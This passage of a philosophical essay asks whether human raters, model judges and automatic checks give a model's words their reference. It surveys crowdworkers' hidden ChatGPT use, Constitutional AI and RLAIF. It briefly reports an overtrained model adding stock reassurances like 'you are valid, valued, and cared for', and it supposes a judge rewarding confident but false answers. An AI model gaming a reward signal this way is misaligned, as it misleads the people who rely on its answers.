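Hurried raters may turn to a language model for answers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's and applied it to the 46 summaries they received. It flagged between 33% and 46% of them as ChatGPT's, depending on how strict they made it. It flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything.

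In July 2023, a month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that mainly serves researchers. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated that about a third of the summaries came from a language model. In a second experiment, directly asking workers not to use one and showing them the abstract as an image lowered the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%. The summaries flagged as model-written kept more of the important keywords than the human ones but were more alike, as the answers of five raters would be if they all relied on one article.

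Summarising invites this kind of help, and later measurements vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), participants answered a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. Using signs such as pasted text, the researchers flagged under 10% of responses on Prolific as suspicious, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm which responses came from a model.

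The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), had more direct evidence. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions were made with its help, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of these assisted submissions. The true rate of AI use may be higher, since most of the workers also used other chatbots.

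About 53% of the assisted submissions, or roughly one in 190 of all submissions, involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer, the kinds of response raters give. Most submissions were for research studies, so the rate could be quite different among people who rate answers for AI companies all day. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), one contractor describes seeing colleagues use AI "all the time". OpenAI's projects forbid this, and reviewers who look for offenders are not allowed to use even a grammar checker. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

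Suppose a rater pastes both answers about Chagas disease into a chatbot and clicks whichever one it recommends. The rater's words still refer to the disease, so the first premise of the reply is still true. The second premise is false even on its weak reading, because the rater needn't have understood or even read the answers. The chatbot is now effectively the rater for training purposes, so the verdict can still depend on the facts, but only as far as the chatbot's recommendation does.

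### Constitutional AI

Some developers openly use a model as the rater. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers. People wrote a list of principles, the "constitution", and a model, rather than people, applied them to compare answers for harmfulness.

| Step | What the models did | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
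| 1. Draft | A helpful model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful answers | 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts, and the ratings that had made the model helpful |
| 2. Revise | The model criticised and rewrote each answer four times, following a principle picked at random each time | 16 principles, and examples of criticisms and revisions |
| 3. Imitate | A pretrained model learned to produce the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones | The prompts for the helpful answers |
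| 4. Compare | The new model wrote pairs of answers, and a feedback model judged which was better under a random principle | 16 principles for comparing answers, and examples of comparisons |
| 5. Score | A reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons | A further 135,296 comparisons, all about helpfulness |
| 6. Reinforce | The new model learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly | Some of the prompts |

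In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the helpful model recommends an app for it. When asked to criticise this answer, the model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. Its revised answer advises the user against hacking the wifi.

The comparisons in step 4 work like a multiple-choice question. The feedback model receives the conversation, a principle and two answers labelled A and B. If it gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, those probabilities become the label for training the reward model. The label therefore includes the feedback model's degree of confidence, whereas a human choice usually records only which answer was preferred.

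People therefore contributed a great deal, even though models produced 57% of the comparisons. But people no longer looked at two particular answers and decided which was more harmful. In Coyne's terms, the feedback model is an extension of the developers, like the inspector who tests vending machines against the franchise-holder's list.

### How well model judges do

Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found the one trained with AI feedback more harmless than one trained on human ratings for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained their objections over ones that merely dodged the question, while the older human ratings had rewarded dodging. Part of the difference may therefore come from better instructions, which human raters could have followed too. Too much training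 made the AI-feedback model add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained some reward models at Google on human preferences and others on a language model's preferences, and kept the rest of the method the same. Because a model may favour whichever answer it sees first, they showed the labelling model each pair in both orders and averaged the results. People then judged the language models trained with each kind of reward model.

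| Test | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to those of the model before feedback | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to that of the model before feedback | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons of the two kinds of model, people preferred the one with AI feedback 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, which is no better than a tie. In the harmlessness test, they judged 64% of the answers from the model without any feedback to be harmless. These tests show that model judges can produce answers that people like. They don't measure whether the answers are true, so a judge that favors confident but false answers could do well if people favor them too.

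In another experiment, which bears more directly on reference, Lee and colleagues used the same starting model as both student and judge for helpful dialogue. An unchanged copy of the model scored the student's answers from 1 to 10, and the student learned from those scores. People preferred the trained student's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time.

The judge and the student began with identical weights, so the judge can't have known anything the student didn't. Feedback must have improved the answers by changing how the student used what it already knew. If human and AI feedback have such similar effects, much of the effect of human ratings may also come from changing how a model uses its existing knowledge.

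### The mix of feedback today

Developers now combine at least three kinds of feedback: human judgements, model judgements and automatically checked rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the last two as extensions of the original method. It describes model judges as stand-ins for human judgement whose biases and overconfidence can distort training. It also discusses ways to combine plentiful but biased labels from models with a small number of good human labels.

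Computer programs can be checked automatically, but financial analyses and advertisements can't. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI for a living, companies therefore pay professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work. The article follows Katya, a former journalist who joined a project with several hundred others. They spent hours on a single task, writing questions that users might ask, then an ideal answer to each, and then a long list of what made the answer ideal.

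Companies still collect ordinary ratings from people. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT, summarise what the user wanted, and rate and criticise several possible replies. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review as well. Google says of some of its raters, in a statement quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, that their scores help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, what these raters know can affect training only by influencing what Google's engineers decide to change.

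The evidence that people's work has changed in kind is clearer than the evidence that they do less of it overall. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, whereas some of its projects in 2026 have more than 10,000. Lee and colleagues estimate that a model can supply comparisons at less than a tenth of the cost of human ones. A computer can check code for almost nothing. That leaves people to write more of the principles, problems and criteria.

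Having experts write criteria for a model to apply may matter more for reference than the number of ratings. Suppose an expert writes that a good answer to "Who built the Statue of Liberty?" must name Bartholdi as the sculptor. Unlike a rater who ranks answers, the expert uses the name "Bartholdi" to refer to him. The criterion also depends on the facts, since the expert would have written another name if someone else had designed the statue. The fact gets into the training through the expert's sentence, but the model that checks answers against it might need only to match the spelling, which it could do without knowing who Bartholdi was.

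### Whether a chain through model judges ends in people

People wrote every model judge's training text and principles, and often rated its earlier answers. Adding a model to the chain need not break the link between a name and what it refers to, just as a photocopy of a photocopy of Shakespeare's name still refers to Shakespeare. But a rater, human or model, who only picks the better of two answers isn't passing on a name for the other model to learn.

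The revised answers in Constitutional AI are a better comparison, because there a model learns from text that another model wrote. If a name can keep its reference when a model picks it up from people's writing, it can presumably keep it when a second model picks it up from the first. But if every user of a name must intend to use it as others do, and models have no such intentions, then the name already lost its reference at the first model, and later human ratings wouldn't restore it.

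The selection account requires verdicts to depend on the facts, and a model judge's verdicts can do so. The judge rewards the answer about the parasite because its training text includes the claim that a parasite causes Chagas disease, and that claim is there because researchers found the parasite. The account doesn't require the judge to have met a patient or to understand anything, just as natural selection gave frogs the means to catch flies without any understanding of flies.

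If a reliable model judge can do the same job as human raters, living in the world isn't what made those raters useful. This supports the claim that feedback can give a model's states content, but counts against the claim that the content comes from raters who live in the world. Automatic checks are a stronger example, because a computer can run a program and correctly report that it crashes without anyone understanding that particular program. States shaped by such checks might depend less on anyone else's understanding than states shaped by ratings, though people still had to write the test. But those states would concern programs and what happens when a computer runs them, while most words are about other things.

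If designers' intentions determine what a model's words refer to, replacing human raters with another model changes little, because the developers who wrote the principles want "harmful" to cover the same things whoever applies it. If readers' interpretations determine it, the choice of rater matters only if it affects how reliable the trained model is.

Suppose developers train two copies of a model to refuse to help with hacking, one using ratings from people and the other using ratings from a model. Both copies warn that breaking into a neighbour's wifi invades their privacy. It would be very strange if "wifi" referred to wifi only in the first copy's warning. A defender of the reply could say that the second copy still inherits its reference from people, through the text used to train the rating model. But the first copy also learned from such text, so the same explanation covers both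 copies without appealing to the human ratings.

Human raters still have an advantage over model judges when the world changes. In Williams's example of the Polish capital, a rater who lives in Kraków can mark down the answer "Warsaw", while a model judge with only the old text will keep rewarding it. Five copies of that judge would agree on the wrong answer, but adding one sentence from the rater to their instructions could correct all five.
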